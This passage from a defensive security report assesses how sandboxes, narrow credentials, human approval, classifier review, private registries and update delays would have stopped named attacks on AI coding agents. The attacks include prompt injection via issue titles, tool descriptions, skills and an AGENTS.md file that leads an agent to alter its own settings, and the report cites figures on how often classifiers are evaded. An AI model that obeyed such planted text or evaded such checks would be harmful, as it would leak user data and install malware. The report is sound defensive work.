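Network limits work best when an attack relies on an unfamiliar server. A list of permitted addresses could have blocked the download in the ClawHub finance skill and the tampered Cursor extension's connection to its attacker. These limits work badly when the data leaves through a service the user needs, such as Microsoft Teams in EchoLeak or GitHub in the Miasma worm.

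For a travel assistant, Meta suggests a narrower limit that lets the agent open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it has constructed itself. The sources must be trusted because ZombieAgent's attacker got around a similar restriction by supplying the addresses.

### Narrow, short-lived credentials

In its security guide for companies, OpenAI says that controls on what an agent may do must keep working when the agent is mistaken or misaligned. A credential can provide such a control, because the service that accepts it enforces the limits. If Ines gives her assistant a token that can only read one repository, the assistant can't use it to publish releases, whatever instructions it reads.

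The tokens in Cline's nightly job had broad access and were long-lived. If the attacker stole the npm token through the triage bot, the theft happened at least eight days before somebody used the token on 17 February. A token valid for an hour would have expired by then. The attacker could still have used it within that hour, so a short lifetime limits the damage but doesn't prevent theft.

A company that limits what a key can do also has to check what the key can read, because Cursor's breach began with a read-only key.

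### How often people approve without reading

Many agents ask the user before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most requests are presumably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

A controlled study gives better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and at one point replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused early in a session, and about 5 per cent refused after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Ines would, and Anthropic was promoting an alternative. But the drop during a session is what we would expect if people stop reading the requests.

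The alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent). The testers refused only six of the commands it had allowed, so using both would have blocked 943 (89.6 per cent). Having a person approve every routine command therefore adds very little to a good automatic check.

The classifier is a less firm limit than a sandbox. Even after Anthropic strengthened it, it missed 7 per cent of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had designed to defeat it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 planted-text scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average without it. OpenAI's equivalent made a clearer difference, lowering the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent. The attackers had developed the planted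 texts against an older Claude model, so the test doesn't fairly rank the two companies.

People seem to read more carefully when an agent asks for approval less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes but 3 per cent of its requests for individual permissions. Users probably rejected many of those plans because they wanted something else, but they must have read the plans to know that. Ines could therefore save her attention for plans and for a few actions she can't undo, such as publishing a release. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

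An approval request also has to show what will really happen. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) requires trusted code, not the agent, to produce the description from the action itself, and each approval to be valid only once and only for that action. The agent must also be unable to answer the request, so a passkey or code must not be stored where the agent can use it. Cursor's dialog in the WhatsApp demonstration violated the spirit of the first requirement, and Claude for Chrome accepted a fake click, a failure related to the last. Even with a perfect dialog, someone may read an accurate description of a harmful action and approve it.

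### Controlling what gets installed

None of these limits does much about postmark-mcp, whose code misused a permission it legitimately had. The surest protection was not to install it.

A company can run a private registry that contains only versions its staff have reviewed, and have its employees' agents install from it instead of from ClawHub or npm. The registry has to keep its own copies, because links to outside repositories would leave it open to the repository takeovers that AIR studied. The registry also becomes a target for attackers, as the cache of Cursor's marketplace did.

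A hash check can expose a swapped extension only if the expected hash comes from the original developer and not from the same cache. A harness that checks the hash every time it loads a component would catch both the trick behind Plugin4Shell and Orca's replacement of an installed skill.

The easiest measure is to have fewer extensions. Going from ten MCP servers to five cuts the number of pairs in which one server could interfere with another from 90 to 20, counting each direction separately. If Ines removes a plugin she no longer uses, she also no longer has to review its updates.

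### Waiting periods and automatic updates

Someone who installs new versions only after a delay lets others find the bad ones first. The length of the delay that would have worked varies a great deal:

| Malicious release | Time until removal or replacement |
|---|---|
| First Python package from the Paperclip attacker | Under two hours, counted to its discovery |
| Cline 2.3.0 | Eight hours |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace | Eleven hours |
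| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | About eight days |
| Paperclip skills | 22 days |

A one-day wait would have kept out the first three. A one-week wait would have left users about a day to install the bad version of postmark-mcp, and would not have helped with the skills. The list contains only attacks that somebody noticed, so it makes waiting look better than it is. Waiting can work without other users becoming victims, though, because monitoring like StepSecurity's would continue even if every customer waited a week.

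Delaying updates also delays security fixes. Automatic updates gave many of Cursor's users the tampered extension, but they are also how most people get those fixes. Researchers usually give a vendor time to fix a flaw before they publish it, which reduces the danger of a short delay. A user who waited a week to install Anthropic's fix to the pinning flaw would still have had it almost three months before AIR published the details.

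For packages inside skills, a short delay probably does even less harm, since Li and colleagues found that attackers could rarely reach the flawed code.

Delaying an update is a mistake when attackers are already using the flaw it fixes, so a company needs a way to let urgent fixes through. It shouldn't rely on release notes to identify these fixes, because the notes may omit a security fix, as Anthropic's did, and an attacker could describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. A warning from the vendor's security team or a public vulnerability database is a better reason to skip the wait.

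Ines could reasonably wait a week by default before installing new releases of packages, plugins and editor extensions, with exceptions that a person approves. She can't apply this delay to remote MCP servers or to web pages that a skill links to, because they change without a new release.

### The measures set against the cases

The author inferred the verdicts below from how each attack worked, not from tests. "Contained" means the attack would have begun but done less harm. The first table covers limits on what an attack can reach.

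| Case | CaMeL | Rule of Two | Sandbox and network limits | Narrow, short-lived credentials | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Not affected, unless a policy also checks the displayed answer | Stopped: Copilot had all three properties | Not affected: the data left through a permitted Microsoft service | Contained: Copilot could have read fewer files | Not affected: a browser loads images without asking |
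| Cline's triage bot | Stopped: the issue title could not add an installation step | Not affected, unless the owner counts the cache as sensitive | Contained, if the limits cut the bot off from the cache | Contained: the token would have expired before 17 February | Contained: a person could have refused the npm release |
| WhatsApp demonstration | Contained at best: the planner trusts tool descriptions, but a policy could limit who receives chats | Stopped, if the owner counts tool descriptions as untrusted | Not affected: WhatsApp was a permitted service | Contained, if the agent could write only to chosen contacts | Not affected in most cases: the dialog hid the stolen text |
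| postmark-mcp | Not affected: the server's code added the recipient | Not affected: the attack used no planted text | Not affected: the copies left through Postmark | Not affected: the server needed permission to send mail | Not affected: the code acted after the approval |
| ClawHub finance skill | Not affected: the user trusted the skill's instructions | Not affected: the malware ran as a separate program | Contained if the agent installed the malware, but not if the user did | Contained: stolen keys would expire, but saved passwords would not | Not affected in most cases: the request looked like normal setup |
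| AIR's landing-page skill | Stopped, but an honest skill that follows online instructions would fail too | Stopped, if the owner counts the linked page as untrusted | Contained: the script could have reached less | Contained: stolen keys would soon expire | Not affected in most cases: the task included installing software |
| Cursor's tampered extension | Not affected: the code ran without the model | Not affected: the code ran without the model | Contained, if the network limits covered the whole computer | Contained: stolen keys would soon expire | Not affected: many copies arrived by automatic update |
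| AGENTS.md in Downloads | Not affected, if the planner reads the file as trusted guidance | Stopped, if the owner counts the file as untrusted | Contained, if the agent could not change its own settings | Contained: stolen keys would soon expire | Not affected in most cases: the steps looked like setup |

The second table covers limits on what can enter. It omits EchoLeak, in which nobody installed anything, and for Cline it refers to the people who installed the bad release.

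| Case | Private registry with review | Hash check on loading | One-week wait | Fewer extensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline 2.3.0 | Stopped, if the reviewer noticed the added script | Stopped for users who had pinned an earlier version | Stopped: a clean version replaced it within eight hours | Not affected: these users wanted Cline |
| WhatsApp demonstration | Not affected: the same program sent both descriptions | Stopped, if the check covers tool descriptions | Not affected: the description changed without a new release | Stopped: few people need a random fact of the day |
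| postmark-mcp | Stopped, if the reviewer noticed the added line | Stopped for users who had pinned an earlier version | Contained: about one day remained in which to install it | Not affected: these users needed an email tool |
| ClawHub finance skill | Stopped: a reviewer would question the outside download | Not affected: the skill was malicious from the start | Contained at best: some malicious skills stayed up longer | Stopped for anyone who did without it |
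| AIR's landing-page skill | Not affected: it had already passed a review | Not affected: the skill's files stayed the same | Not affected: the linked page changed later | Stopped for anyone who did without it |
| Paperclip skills | Stopped, if staff copied them before 11 July or read every file | Stopped for users who had pinned the clean version | Not affected: they stayed up for 22 days | Stopped for anyone who did without them |
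| Cursor's tampered extension | Stopped, if staff got the file from Anthropic | Stopped, if the hash came from Anthropic | Stopped: it lasted eleven hours | Not affected: these users wanted Claude Code |
| AGENTS.md in Downloads | Contained: it would block the package, but not the changed settings | Not affected, unless the agent loads only approved instruction files | Not affected: the file was not a release | Not affected: the file was not an extension |
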